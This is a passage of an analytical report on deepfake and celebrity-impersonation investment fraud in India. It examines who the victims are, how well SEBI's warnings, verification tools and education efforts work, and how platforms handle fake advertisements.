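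A fraudster who buys advertisements can find more victims either by making the fake more persuasive or by showing it to more people. If a better fake raises the share of viewers who pay by 22 percent, showing the old advertisement to 22 percent more people produces the same number of victims, as long as the extra viewers are just as easy to persuade. Realism probably matters more when a fake has to convince one particular person, such as the Arup employee who joined the fake video meeting.

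Deepfakes could become common in scam advertisements without being any more persuasive than what they replace. Once a lip-synced clip of Sitharaman speaking Telugu costs no more than a recut interview, fraudsters have good reason to use it, even if it brings in the same number of victims per thousand views.

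## Who loses money to these schemes?

Most Indians known to have lost money to investment scams are between 30 and 60, and many have degrees and good jobs. American researchers who compared known victims with other investors found that the victims were also fairly well off and traded often. Older people stand out mainly for how much they lose. None of the large studies separates victims who saw a deepfake from victims who didn't, so the profile of deepfake victims depends on a few hundred British reports, a handful of Indian ones and one American total.

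### Age, sex and occupation in Indian records

The figures Indian newspapers quote most come from an I4C report on investment scams in major cities. *Over 30,000 Indians duped in investment scams; Bengaluru, Delhi-NCR, Hyderabad worst hit* (Singh, 2025) gives the period only as the six months before late October 2025. In that time, more than 30,000 people lost over ₹1,500 crore. Bengaluru, Hyderabad and the region around Delhi accounted for nearly 65 percent of the cases. People aged 30 to 60 made up 76 percent of the victims, and the 2,829 people over 60 made up 8.62 percent, which leaves about 15 percent under 30.

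The published average loss of ₹51.38 lakh conflicts with other figures in the coverage, so one number must be wrong. If 2,829 people are 8.62 percent of the total, there were about 32,800 victims, who lost roughly ₹4.6 lakh each. Mathrubhumi's *Cyber crime surge* also prints the ₹51.38 lakh average next to the statement that Delhi had the highest average loss of any city, at ₹8 lakh. A misplaced decimal point would explain the discrepancy, since ₹5.138 lakh fits the other figures well.

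The report also covers only a fraction of the investment fraud reported in India. According to national figures for 2025, Indians filed an average of about 4.9 lakh investment fraud complaints per half-year, 15 times as many as I4C counted here, with an average loss of about ₹1.7 lakh. I4C's age profile therefore describes a group of fairly large urban cases, and the press accounts don't explain how I4C chose them.

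Figures that the Home Ministry gave Parliament in August 2026 cover the whole country, but they include cyber fraud of every kind. According to *Cyber Fraud* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, 103,488 senior citizens reported losing ₹4,005 crore in 2025, and 463,114 women reported losing ₹3,765 crore. Senior citizens made about 4 percent of that year's complaints and lost 18 percent of the money. Their average loss of ₹3.9 lakh was almost five times everyone else's. Women made about 19 percent of the complaints and lost about ₹81,000 each, slightly less than the other complainants. (The headline total of ₹7,769 crore adds the two groups together, so it probably counts older women twice.)

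These averages are far above what most complainants lose because a small number of very large losses pull them up. Losses above ₹50 lakh made up 35 percent of the money reported, according to I4C's slides, *Trends in Cybercrimes & Banking abuse* (2024).

Indian police often remark on how educated the victims are. Shikha Goel, who heads Telangana's Cyber Security Bureau, said almost 60 percent of the state's cyberfraud victims were "highly educated" and mentioned software workers and doctors in particular (Telecom Live, *60 per cent cyberfraud victims in Telangana highly educated*). Doctors in the state had lost ₹30 crore, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Doctors In Telangana Lost Rs 30 Crores To Cyber Fraud* (2026). Senjo (2026) reports in *Can top professionals fall for cyber fraud?* that researchers at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai, found bankers, public-sector officers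 and even people with cybersecurity certificates among the victims they studied.

A 46-year-old retired IT professional in Pune lost ₹4.43 crore despite having about 15 years' experience of the stock market, according to Prokerala's *Retired Pune IT professional duped of Rs 4.43 crore in investment scam* (2026). He saw an advertisement on Telegram in March 2026 and joined a WhatsApp group that used the name of the bank HSBC. His fake account showed profits of more than ₹26 crore. His experience may have helped the fraudsters, because share-tip groups and trading apps were familiar to him.

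None of this shows that education makes people easier to deceive. A list of victims' occupations is hard to interpret without knowing who was exposed to the schemes.

### How Indians invest, and whom they listen to

The best source on that is *Investor Survey 2025*, which SEBI, India's market regulator, published in September 2025. It is about investing rather than fraud. Between May and July 2025, interviewers visited 91,950 households across almost all of India and spoke to the most educated member of each. They then questioned 53,357 people in more detail, including 21,184 from households that held shares, mutual funds or similar products.

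Only 9.5 percent of Indian households invest in this way, and the rate rises steeply with education. It is 3 percent where the most educated member left school by the tenth standard, 19 percent for graduates and 27 percent for postgraduates. Applying those rates to the number of households interviewed at each level suggests that about two-thirds of investing households include a graduate. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the survey overrepresented urban households. Still, if fraudsters picked investors at random, most of their victims would be graduates. The 60 percent in Telangana is therefore unsurprising, although it also covers frauds unrelated to investing.

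The same reasoning partly explains the concentration in big cities. In the nine largest, 23 percent of households invest, more than twice the national rate. Mumbai's absence from I4C's three worst-hit areas is harder to explain, because 17 percent of households in Maharashtra invest, compared with 12 percent in Karnataka, Bengaluru's state. Fraudsters may prefer cities with many well-paid IT workers, or people in Bengaluru may be more willing to report fraud.

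Many Indian investors also take advice in the places where these scams operate. For investment information, 59 percent turn to friends, family and colleagues, 56 percent to "finfluencers" (people who give financial advice on social media), and 34 percent to online communities such as WhatsApp and Telegram groups. Only 21 percent use the websites of official and industry bodies such as SEBI and the exchanges. Someone who joins a chat group after seeing a famous face recommend a share on Instagram is therefore behaving much as millions of investors already do.

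The survey's most quoted finding is that 62 percent of investors make "some or most" of their investment decisions on finfluencers' recommendations, according to its summary. Saying that these investors rely on finfluencers is a little too strong, because the figure would include a person who once bought a share after watching a video. Regulators should worry more that 93 percent of investors consider finfluencers at least moderately credible, because a fraudster who copies the format gains some of that trust.

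Many investors also know little about finance. The interviewers asked people how closely they followed the market and whether savings earning 5 percent a year would buy more or less after a year of 6 percent inflation. Only 36 percent of investors scored medium or high, compared with 53 percent of affluent investors. Even a wealthy professional who has held shares for years may not know enough to recognize a fake platform.

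Awareness of current frauds may do more to prevent losses than schooling does. *Decoding the extent and exposure of financial fraud among DFS customers* (2023), by the consultancy MicroSave, found this among people who use digital financial services. It also found that people who had encountered fraud before, or knew a victim, were more careful.

In March 2024 the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, surveyed 1,615 Indian retail investors. Its report, *Clicks and Credibility* (2025), found that just over 8 percent of those who followed finfluencers said the advice had duped them; the figure was 14 percent among those over 40. The question seems to cover bad advice as well as outright fraud, so these figures don't measure how many were defrauded. They do suggest that middle-aged investors fare worse than young ones even when both follow finfluencers.

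### Comparing victims with other investors

Earlier research found that investment fraud victims were more likely than other Americans to be male, white, married and better off, but this may be true of investors in general. To learn whether victims differ from other investors, researchers have to question both. *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (Deliema, Shadel and Pak, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 214 known victims in the United States and 813 general investors reached by dialling random numbers. With groups of that size, a difference of less than about eight percentage points is hard to distinguish from chance.

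ThinkAdvisor's *Are some people more susceptible to investment fraud than others?* (2017) summarises an early version of the results, published by the American seniors' organisation AARP. Victims were more likely than other investors to make five or more investment decisions a year and to be open to unsolicited calls and emails. They also got more targeted calls from brokers. They were more willing to take risks, preferred unregulated investments and tended to see accumulating wealth as a measure of success. Doug Shadel, one of the researchers, warned in AARP's *Who is most likely to fall prey to investment fraud?* that someone with all these traits would not necessarily lose money.

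The interviews took place after the fraud, so some answers may reflect its effects. The call centres in the "Scam Empire" leak called their victims again with offers to recover the money, so frequent sales calls may be a result of having paid as well as a cause. Answers about wealth and risk could also change after a large loss. The trading habits are less likely to be a consequence, since people who have just lost their savings have less money to trade with.

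According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's summary of earlier American profiling studies, investment fraud victims are more likely than non-victims to be financially literate, married and male, to have a college degree and to earn at least $35,000 a year. Studies of scams in general can give a different impression because they mix very different victims, such as the Pune investor and someone who pays a bogus recruiter because they are out of work. The FINRA Foundation's *Exposed to Scams* (2025), from the research arm of the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists financial fragility among the known correlates of victimisation, but it covers lottery, employment and fake-debt scams as well as investment fraud.

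### Why older victims lose more

There are reasons for the stereotype of the older victim. The Penang Institute, a Malaysian think tank, cites research that attributes older people's susceptibility to cognitive decline, physical limitations, weak digital skills and social isolation. It adds that they are more likely to have savings, which can make them targets even without these weaknesses.

Differences in savings alone could produce the gap seen in India. Suppose 1,000 people in their thirties have ₹4 lakh each and 1,000 people in their late sixties have ₹20 lakh each. If ten people in each group fall for the same scheme and lose half their savings, the younger victims lose ₹20 lakh in total and the older victims lose ₹1 crore, five times as much, although both groups were equally easy to deceive. Fraudsters widen the gap further when they spend more time on customers with more money, as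 the call centres did.

British data fit this picture. In 2024 the country's national fraud reporting centre received 25,843 reports of investment fraud, with losses of £649 million. People aged 35 to 44 filed the most reports, but people aged 55 to 64 lost the most, according to the City of London Police, the lead British force on fraud. The amount lost also rose with the victim's age in the previous year's data. One person lost £11.9 million that year, which shows how much a single case can affect a total.

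Older people may be easier to deceive than complaint figures suggest. Roughly one Indian in ten is over 60, and this group makes only 4 percent of the cyber fraud complaints, but it also uses the internet less. Its risk per hour online could well be higher than anyone else's. American figures don't settle the question either. According to AARP's *New FBI Report*, the Federal Trade Commission, which collects consumer complaints, recorded losses of $4.3 billion among people aged 50 and over in 2025 and $2.3 billion among younger adults. Those sums make up well under half of the $15.9 billion total, presumably because many people don't give their age.

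### Who is missing from the figures

A fraud victim appears in the records only if a fraudster reached them and they paid, realised what had happened and told someone. Differences between groups at any of these steps will look like differences in gullibility.

People most often confuse susceptibility with the first step, exposure to the offer. The City of London Police said of its 2024 data that people aged 35 to 44 were "more likely to be targeted", but the data are reports from people who lost money, so they can't show who received the offers. Suppose that 80 of every 100 city professionals see a scam pitch in a year and 2 percent of those pay, while 20 of every 100 retired people see one and 6 percent of those pay. There would be 1.6 victims per 100 professionals and 1.2 per 100 retired people, even though a retired person who saw the pitch was three times as likely to pay.

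Houtti, Roy and colleagues asked 8,369 people in 12 countries about exposure and loss separately, and found that residents of less affluent countries lose money to scams more often. India was not one of the 12. The closest Indian equivalent is a survey of about 500 people for the mobile industry body GSMA (2025), in which 53 percent had been exposed to a scam at some point. The sample is large enough to show that exposure is common, but too small to break the losses down by age or income.

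The 4.8 percent reporting rate that Mengesha and colleagues took from American surveys is an average for all victims. If every group reported at that rate, the complaints would be a small but representative sample of victims. But if people over 60 reported 3 percent of frauds and younger people 6 percent, older victims would look half as common in the complaints, relative to younger ones, as they really are.

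Nobody has measured how often older and younger victims in India report fraud, and it isn't obvious which group reports more. An older person may not know about the 1930 helpline, or may fear that their children will take over the household's money. But older victims lose more, and people have much more reason to go to the police over a loss of ₹20 lakh than over ₹2,000. Arun Kumar Verma, a cybercrime official with the Delhi police, told the German broadcaster DW that many victims don't report because they don't know the procedure or are ashamed of having been fooled.

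Shame also affects research, because some victims deny to interviewers that they were ever defrauded. The American profiling studies therefore began with people already known to be victims, but these people may be angrier, poorer or more persistent than victims who kept quiet.

The comparison group will also contain some hidden victims, though probably too few to matter much. Estimates of how many people fall victim vary widely, as Kieffer and Mottola discuss in *Understanding and Combating Investment Fraud*. One estimate is that about 7 percent of older investors will be victims at some point, while their own calculation from a 2012 survey gives 10 percent of Americans aged 40 and over. At those rates, between 57 and 81 of the 813 general investors in Deliema and colleagues' survey would have been victims, which would shrink the measured differences by a tenth at most.

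### Are deepfake victims different?

Victims of AI impersonation might differ from victims of other investment fraud for two reasons. A deepfake of a famous person reaches that person's admirers, and a cloned voice might fool people who would have laughed at a badly written advertisement. Some evidence supports the first reason.

In 2024, 537 British investment fraud reports involved the identity of a well-known person. Fraudsters impersonated Martin Lewis, who gives money advice on television, in 44 percent of them, Elon Musk in 40 percent and the presenter Jeremy Clarkson in 8 percent. Victims of the Lewis impersonations were between 31 and 93 years old, and 68 percent of them were 60 or over. The City of London Police suggest that older people know him from daytime television. The choice of celebrity seems to influence who loses money, although fraudsters may also have placed the Lewis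 advertisements where older people would see them.

The reports are a better guide to celebrity impersonation than to deepfakes. The police mention AI-generated images and videos but don't say how many reports involved them, and the total would also include reports of a photograph of Lewis beside an invented quotation.

The 537 reports were only about 2 percent of all British investment fraud reports that year, and the losses, a little over £10 million, were about 1.5 percent of the total. The average loss was roughly £19,000 per report, against £25,000 for investment fraud as a whole. The count is probably too low, because some victims will have forgotten the advertisement or not thought it worth mentioning. But even if the true number were five times higher, nine victims in ten would have come to the fraud some other way.

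In the United States, people aged 60 and over lost $352 million of the $893 million reported lost in AI-related complaints to the FBI in 2025, according to AARP. The table shows this figure alongside others for the same age group.

| What the figure measures | Share from people over about 60 |
|---|---|
| India: complaints of all cyber fraud, 2025 | 4% |
| India: money lost to all cyber fraud, 2025 | 18% |
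| India: victims in I4C's report on investment scams in cities, 2025 | 8.6% |
| US: money lost to all internet crime, 2025 | 37% |
| US: money lost in AI-related complaints, 2025 | 39% |
| Britain: reports of investment fraud using Martin Lewis's identity, 2024 | 68% |

The two American shares are almost the same, so they give no sign that AI has shifted losses towards older people. But AI-related complaints include both cloned-voice calls from supposed grandchildren, which target older people, and investment frauds in which the victim only mentioned AI. Combining these cases could easily hide a real difference among victims of fake endorsements.

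In the 13 Indian cases where a loss followed a fake of a famous person, the victims tended to be older than those in I4C's report. Four were over 60, and a fifth case involved an elderly couple. If the ages of such victims matched those in I4C's report, four or more out of 13 would be over 60 only about 2 percent of the time. But newspapers favor stories about pensioners who lose their savings, which could account for the whole difference.

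Research on older people's reactions to deepfakes has concentrated on calls in which a scammer poses as a grandchild. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) reports on six focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at a residential facility in the north-eastern United States. It builds on earlier findings that older adults are not inherently more vulnerable to scams, although these calls target them. Most participants already knew of the danger, and their defences depended on family. They would ring the relative, use an agreed code word or ask a question only a grandchild could answer. One woman had asked a caller which of her three grandsons he was, and he hung up.

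None of these methods works against a fake minister, because people don't share code words with politicians such as Nirmala Sitharaman. Ringing a relative before paying would still help. However, a 37-person discussion among people who live close to others is weak evidence about people who have nobody to ring, who are the people the stereotype describes.

### "Panic and greed"

Police and security companies often attribute fraud to the victim's character. In *From Code to Crisis*, a post by the cybersecurity company 63SATS about Indian technology workers, an unnamed cybercrime officer calls panic and greed the triggers that fraudsters exploit.

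The claim about greed has a little support. The American victims cared more about accumulating wealth than other investors did, and 24 percent of the Indian investors in SEBI's survey had started partly for quick gains from small investments. But nearly everyone who invests wants more money, and 72 percent of those surveyed by SEBI gave high growth as a reason. Greed explains who becomes a victim only if the people who paid were greedier than those who saw the same offer and didn't. Deliema and colleagues' comparison comes closest to testing this, but the victims in it also traded more and received more calls than the other investors.

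Caution can also lead people into these schemes. In SEBI's survey, 80 percent of households put the safety of their capital first, as did 71 percent of people who already owned shares. Only 10 percent of share owners were comfortable with high risk. Fraudsters appeal to cautious savers by promising safety, as when the fake Ratan Tata recommended "risk-free" investments. A large guaranteed return that a minister appears to endorse attracts cautious savers as much as greedy ones, and the survey suggests that there are many more cautious savers.

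Greed is also a poor explanation for the later payments. When Annika Gustafson and the man in Mangaluru paid invented taxes and penalties, they were trying to get their own money out. The title of a 2026 study of people's emotions during financial scams, *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately*, suggests that need can also override doubt. The IIT Madras researchers found that fraudsters often caught people during personal stress or upheaval, and described the effect as an "engineered brain freeze". People looking back on a disaster tend to find reasons for it, so that finding would be stronger with a comparison group who went through similar stress and didn't pay.

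Some Indian commentators argue that the emphasis on character does harm. MicroSave's *Scammed by design* (2026) describes fraud as a carefully engineered system that relies on trust, urgency and the shame that keeps victims silent. Telangana Today's opinion article *Hyderabad cyber fraud and the myth of ‘careless user’* (2026) makes a similar argument about fake banking apps and blames security systems that assume people never make mistakes. Both pieces are arguments, and neither measures how many more victims would come forward if officials stopped blaming them.

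Victims in the IIT Madras study described shame, insomnia and depression, and their losses ran from thousands of rupees to more than ₹1 crore. A victim who expects the police to call them greedy may put off calling the 1930 helpline, giving the fraudsters time to move the money between accounts.

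## Do official warnings, verification tools and investor education protect people?

Official warnings on their own probably protect few people. When a Danish bank sent a warning to its customers over 40, researchers could not detect any drop in fraud. Short lessons about investment fraud do better, but their effect fades within months unless the lessons are repeated. India's most promising tool is a lookup that shows whether a bank account belongs to a registered firm. It works no matter how convincing a fake video is, but there seem to be no public figures on how many investors use it.

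### What Indian authorities tell investors

NSE keeps a running file of SEBI's press releases. The cautions in it from August 2025 to July 2026 cover trading schemes that claim to use foreign institutional accounts, "digital gold", unregistered bond platforms, account handlers, forged tax notices and the Boss Scam. Only the Boss Scam caution mentions deepfakes, and SEBI addressed it to companies. The file has no advice for an investor who has just seen a fake video of an exchange chief. Warnings about such videos come from the exchanges, the Reserve Bank and the government's PIB Fact Check.

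The most useful notices give investors a fact they can use to recognize a fraud. Brokers collect the transaction tax on every trade and SEBI does not send demands for it, so a letter on SEBI's letterhead that asks for unpaid transaction tax is a forgery. Other advice is vaguer. In April 2025, SEBI warned about private chat groups that call themselves "VIP" or "institutional" and told investors to use "caution and due diligence" in checking whether a firm's social media account was genuine, according to The Hitavada's *SEBI cautions public against fraudulent activities on social media platforms* (2025). Investors will find that advice hard to follow if they don't know what a genuine account looks like.

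Fact-checks are more specific, but each one covers a single clip. On 31 July 2026 the magazine Organiser reported that PIB had exposed a deepfake in which Sitharaman endorsed a scheme paying ₹70,000 a day. The clip that Hindustan Times described the same day promised ₹2.5 lakh a month, about an eighth as much, so PIB may have dealt with two videos. Someone who sees a third video promising a different sum has to work out for themselves that it is also fake.

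Nobody seems to have measured how far the warnings lag behind the fakes. Even a late warning could help, because victims often pay for months. The Kozhikode man had been sending money for nearly 14 months when PIB published its verdict, and he kept paying until November. The warning could have saved him money only if it had reached him and he had connected it with a video he had seen more than a year earlier.

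Most investors probably never see these texts. Only about a fifth of them use official websites for investment information, and the notices in NSE's file are in English. SEBI has therefore started contacting investors directly. In February 2026 it began a trial of automated calls in several languages, using AI from the Indian company Sarvam. By October it also had a WhatsApp channel in eleven languages, according to The Indian Awaaz's *SEBI Steps Up Measures to Protect Investors from Online Financial Fraud* (2026).

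SEBI's largest campaign, Project Jagrook, began on 5 October 2026. At the launch, the regulator's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, urged people not to invest just because someone told them to (Webindia123, *Do not invest because someone told you to, says SEBI chief*, 2026). The campaign will use regional languages and work with the ministry for village councils to reach rural areas (Prasad, *Sebi's Nation Wide Investor Awareness Project Jagrook For Students, Rural India*, 2026).

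Madhya Pradesh is the first state to adopt SEBI's Project Jagrook on a large scale, and every government college there will teach students about safe investing, according to The Hitavada's *SEBI’s ‘Project Jagrook’ comes to MP* (2026). Students are easy to reach, but most known victims are between 30 and 60. The state's plan to train police officers and welfare staff to pass the message on may help that group more.

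People who get a warning by phone may not be able to tell whether the caller is genuine. An anti-fraud expert at the Danish bank told researchers that there was "something weird" about banks and police telling people not to trust callers who claim to be from a bank or the police. To make its awareness calls recognisable, SEBI makes them from one published number in a series that starts with 1600, and it has told the firms it regulates to use the same series when they call existing customers. This helps people who know the rule, but it does little for someone who left a phone number on a fake trading site and expects a call from a stranger.

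### Checking a seller before paying

Suppose that an investor has seen a video, joined a WhatsApp group, and now wants to send ₹50,000 to the "broker" behind it. SEBI's tools allow four checks, which should take only a few minutes:

1. Look up the firm on SEBI's website, under "Recognised Intermediaries". A stockbroker's registration number consists of the letters INZ and nine digits, as Juneja (2026), in *Before Trusting Any Stockbroker*, explains.
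2. Find the trading app in SEBI's list of authentic apps, and ignore any download link from the chat.
3. Enter the account number and the bank branch code in SEBI Check, which is available on SEBI's website and in its Saarthi app. It shows whether the account belongs to a registered firm, and also accepts UPI IDs and QR codes.
4. For a UPI payment, look for an ID with "@valid" in it, such as abc.brk@validhdfc. The "brk" stands for broker, and mutual funds have "mf" instead. A thumbs-up inside a green triangle should appear on the payment screen.

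The last two checks date from October 2025. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, issues the "@valid" handle only to registered firms, so a fraudster can't simply create one.

Two other measures are meant to help investors recognise genuine firms before they pay. Since 1 May 2026, regulated firms and their agents have had to show their registered name and number on the home page of their social media accounts and at the start of every video about the securities market. The rule, in SEBI's *Ease of Doing Investment (EoDI)* (2026), covers closed groups on WhatsApp and Telegram as well as public posts. SEBI also wants Google Play to show a verified badge on genuine trading apps. It asked platforms for such a label in November 2025 and was still working on it with Google at the end of October 2026.

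| Check | Fraud it would stop | How a fraudster could get a victim past it |
|---|---|---|
| SEBI's register | Invented brokers and advisers | Borrow the name and number of a real firm |
| SEBI Check | Payments to mule accounts | Claim that a "partner" or tax office collects the money, or ask for cryptocurrency |
| "@valid" UPI ID | Payments to a fake broker's UPI ID | Ask for a bank transfer instead |
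| Name and number on social media | Tips from unregistered accounts | Copy a real firm's details onto the video |
| Google Play badge (planned) | Counterfeit trading apps in the store | Send a link to an app or website outside the store |

The register is the easiest check to get past. SEBI warned in April 2025 about fraudsters who show fake registration certificates or pose as registered firms, and the retired IT professional in Pune had joined a group that used HSBC's name. Looking up a real name in the register confirms that the firm exists, but not that the person in the chat works for it. The display rule has the same weakness, because honest firms follow it but a fraudster can paste a real broker's number over a deepfake in seconds. It would still help if investors learned to treat a missing number as a warning and to check the numbers that do appear.

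SEBI Check is harder to beat because it verifies the account that an investor is asked to pay into. A fraudster can copy a broker's name, logo and registration number, and an exchange chief's face, but gets no money if the victim pays into the real broker's account. The fraudster therefore has to supply a different account, which will fail the check.

The fraudster must therefore persuade the victim to skip the check or ignore the result. The excuses in the table are guesses, but callers who invented a penalty for a mistyped branch code would probably think of similar ones. An agent who can see the victim's screen, as Annika Gustafson's could, might also direct the victim to a fake copy of SEBI's website.

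Some victims may also see no reason to use SEBI's tools. A person who believes that the finance minister is offering a government scheme, or that a foreign company is selling Bitcoin, may not see the payment as a matter for the securities regulator. The fake Sitharaman videos, which led to more of the known Indian losses than any other fakes, are an example.

*SEBI Launches Verified UPI IDs to Curb Market Frauds*, a summary by the coaching institute Vajiram and Ravi, reports that 8,000 to 9,000 firms were due to move to verified UPI IDs and that their old IDs will stop working on 11 December 2026. After that, a "broker" who asks for money at an ordinary UPI ID is almost certainly a fraud.

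However, SEBI (2025) introduced the handles as an additional way to pay, so bank transfers remain normal. UPI payments to these handles are limited to ₹5 lakh a day, according to Lawrbit's *SEBI Launches Validated UPI Handles*. The limit gives a fraudster a believable reason to ask for a bank transfer instead.

At the launch, SEBI gave usage figures only for firms. Brokers serving more than 90 percent of investors, and all mutual funds, had adopted the handle by October 2025. Nearly every investor could therefore pay in the new way, but the figures don't show how many do. Counts of SEBI Check lookups, and of those that found no registered firm, would be far more informative. The 1930 helpline could also ask callers whether they had checked the account before they paid.

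SEBI made its automated calls to only a sample of investors. If it chose the sample at random, it could compare how often those investors and the others used SEBI Check afterwards, but the announcement of the calls did not include a plan to do so. According to Amar Ujala's *SEBI* (2026), Pandey again recommended SEBI Check at the October launch, in a talk that also covered fake apps and mule accounts.

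### How long a lesson lasts

The most informative trial of fraud education, *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2022), randomly divided about 2,000 US adults into three groups. One watched a three-minute video about investment fraudsters' techniques, including promises of huge returns, claims of expertise and false urgency. Another read the same material, and the third received nothing. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how willing they would be to invest in several offers, some genuine and others from real fraud cases.

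The immediate effect was large. In the researchers' earlier summary (Burke, Perez-Arce and colleagues, 2021), people without a lesson rated the fraudulent offers 5.4 on average, compared with 3.0 for the readers and 3.2 for the viewers. Six months later, people who had taken one lesson were no better at avoiding the fraudulent offers than people who had taken none. Participants who took a second lesson after three months averaged 5.2 at six months, against 5.8 for people without any lesson. This 10 percent reduction was less than a quarter of the original effect.

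The lessons did not help people with low financial literacy. This matters in India, where most investors scored low on SEBI's test of financial knowledge. The American study measured literacy with a different test, so its result may not carry over, but short lessons may well be least helpful to the people who need them most. After six months, participants in every group still preferred the fraudulent offers to the genuine ones.

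An Indian trial had more lasting results. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) tested a mobile game on 3,000 people. One group played it for about 15 minutes, working through simulated scams and afterwards learning the names of the tricks, which included fake authority, invented testimonials and small requests that grow. A second group spent about 10 minutes on awareness videos and safety tips from sources such as government agencies and news channels. A third played an unrelated game.

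Before and after, all participants judged ten scenarios, five of which were scams. The players improved more than either of the other groups, and their improvement was still there 21 days later. The awareness videos had a smaller effect.

The game teaches people to question authority in general, which is the right lesson for dealing with a fake minister. But the people who designed it also ran the trial. They retested the players and the video group but not the third group, so we can't tell how much of the lasting improvement came from practice at the test. Players are also told that the game is about scams, whereas people scrolling through Instagram get no such hint.

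People may behave quite differently outside a trial. In September 2020 Spar Nord, a Danish bank, sent customers over 40 a short message through its online banking system. It warned about callers who pose as officials and told customers never to give out their login codes. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) compared 247 fraud victims from the six months before and after the message with 1,200 other customers. If the message had worked, fraud should have fallen among customers over 40 relative to younger ones, but none of the study's statistical models showed a significant effect.

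The study had so few victims that it could have missed a modest benefit. Only 24 of the 247 cases were investment fraud, and the message did not mention investment fraud, so the study did not test SEBI's warnings. It does show that a message may achieve little when nobody can be sure that customers read it. Many investors receive SEBI's notices in a less favourable way, through a newspaper or an exchange's website instead of their own bank.

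Personal warnings have a better record. Jensen and colleagues describe an American study in which volunteers telephoned 895 past fraud victims. The people they warned were less likely to cooperate with a mock fraud two or four weeks later. In Western Australia, the government used money transfer records to find people who were probably paying fraudsters and sent them letters. The Behavioural Insights Team reports that 73 percent of those who received a letter stopped sending money and another 13 percent sent less. The true effect is smaller, because some would have stopped anyway when they ran out of money or became suspicious. But the letters reached people while they were losing money, as PIB's verdict would have needed to do in Kozhikode.

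The Canadian simulation in which AI-enhanced scams drew 22 percent more money also compared an early lesson with a warning at the moment of choice. A short lesson beforehand cut investment in the AI-enhanced scams by 10 percent, while a simulated browser plug-in that flagged high-risk offers on screen cut it by 31 percent, according to the Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*. Those cuts would reduce the average investment of $5,328 to roughly $4,800 after the lesson and $3,700 with the plug-in. The lesson therefore offset only about half of the increase due to AI.

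The researchers decided in advance which posts the plug-in would flag, but a real plug-in would make mistakes. The Behavioural Insights Team cites research on an "implied truth effect", in which people trust unlabelled posts more when other posts carry warnings. A scam that the plug-in missed could therefore look safer than it would without the plug-in.

A warning may also count for less once a scammer is talking to the victim. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a paper on detecting phone scams with AI, tested 60 people in a simulated scam call. The half who received a single warning were only slightly more suspicious than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group was too small to rule out a useful effect. Still, most of the money in the "Scam Empire" leak changed hands after the first call, when an agent was there to explain away any doubt.

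None of these trials used a deepfake of a public figure. A University of Mannheim trial is closer to the Indian schemes because it tests whether short lessons help Germans aged 18 to 45 recognise fraudulent investment tips on social media. According to its registry entry, *Effects of Brief Educational Interventions on Learning to Critically Assess Investment Tips*, the trial was due to end on 8 December 2026.

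### Distrust of genuine offers

A lesson that makes people suspicious of everything would reduce fraud but also seriously deter them from genuine offers. In the American trial, readers' willingness to invest fell by 2.4 points for fraudulent offers and by 0.6 points for genuine ones. The effect on genuine offers had disappeared six months later, even among people who had received a reminder. In the Indian trial, both the game and the awareness videos made people warier of genuine cashback rewards and shopping discounts, but this effect had also disappeared after 21 days. Roy and colleagues note that *Can you spot a scam?*, a study of scam education in Kenya by Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues, found similar wariness.

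The drawback seems small and temporary, but it still matters to SEBI, which wants more people to invest. Project Jagrook followed a survey in which 63 percent of households knew about securities products but few owned any. A campaign that tells newcomers to enter the market but distrust most of what they hear about it will probably work better if it gives them a way to tell genuine offers from fraudulent ones. SEBI's tools provide this, unlike general appeals for vigilance.

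### Who should do the checking?

Critics object that warnings shift responsibility from the companies and agencies that could stop fraud to the people it targets. The British consumer group Which? showed 514 adults a mixture of real and deepfake videos, and seven in ten misjudged at least one, according to *Realistic deepfakes leave people at the ‘mercy of scammers’* (Fox, 2026). Which? concluded that the government should make sure the communications regulator can act against technology firms that fail to block scams. The objection is strongest against advice to spot deepfakes by looking closely at a video, because many people can't do that reliably.

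Indian critics add that such advice encourages victim-blaming. If SEBI tells everyone to verify before investing, a victim who didn't can look careless and may be slower to report the loss. Pandey's message about not investing on someone's word has this drawback, since most people normally decide by trusting a friend, an adviser or an official.

Defenders can reply that an investor who makes a habit of looking up every new account in SEBI Check before the first payment doesn't need to recognise a cloned voice, understand shares or remember the latest scam. The same habit would also have worked against the forged articles and plain links that scammers used before deepfakes. SEBI also asked the large platforms in November 2025 to let only registered firms advertise investments, so it has not relied on investors alone.

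*Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026), a survey-based study of students, suggests that tools for verifying claims in context may work better than broad warnings about fake testimonials, though it did not test this.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on how many people would look up an account before paying while a friendly adviser is urging them to hurry. No trial has measured this for SEBI Check, though one would be cheap to run. Researchers could teach half of a group of investors to look up the account first, then a month later show the whole group a persuasive offer with a payment deadline and count how many do so. If few did, there would be a much stronger case for moving the check into the banking app, where it could run automatically.

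## How quickly do platforms remove impersonation advertisements, and what makes them act?

The best public evidence on removal times in India comes from a lawsuit in which NSE gave the court, in 2024, a list of 11 fake Facebook pages it had reported. Six of them had stayed online for 16 days after the report. Since February 2026 Indian law has given platforms two or three hours to act after a complaint or an official notice arrives, but platforms don't publish how long fakes run before then. Platforms seem to move faster when they could lose money or legal protection by delaying. Checking who is paying for an advertisement before it runs looks more promising than any removal deadline.

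### The route from upload to removal

An impersonation advertisement needs an advertiser account, a page to post from and a payment to the platform. On Facebook, software reviews most advertisements before they run, and people look at only a small share. Fraudsters have long evaded this review by cloaking, where the link opens a harmless page for the reviewer and the scam page for everyone else.

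A chain of links can also hide where the selling takes place from a reviewer who looks only at the advertisement. The Bombay High Court's *National Stock Exchange of India Ltd. Versus Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), an interim order in NSE's lawsuit, describes advertisements from a Facebook page called "Stock Analyst" that carried a fake video of NSE's chief executive, Ashishkumar Chauhan. The page linked to a website whose name was a meaningless string of letters, and that website sent visitors to the messaging app LINE.

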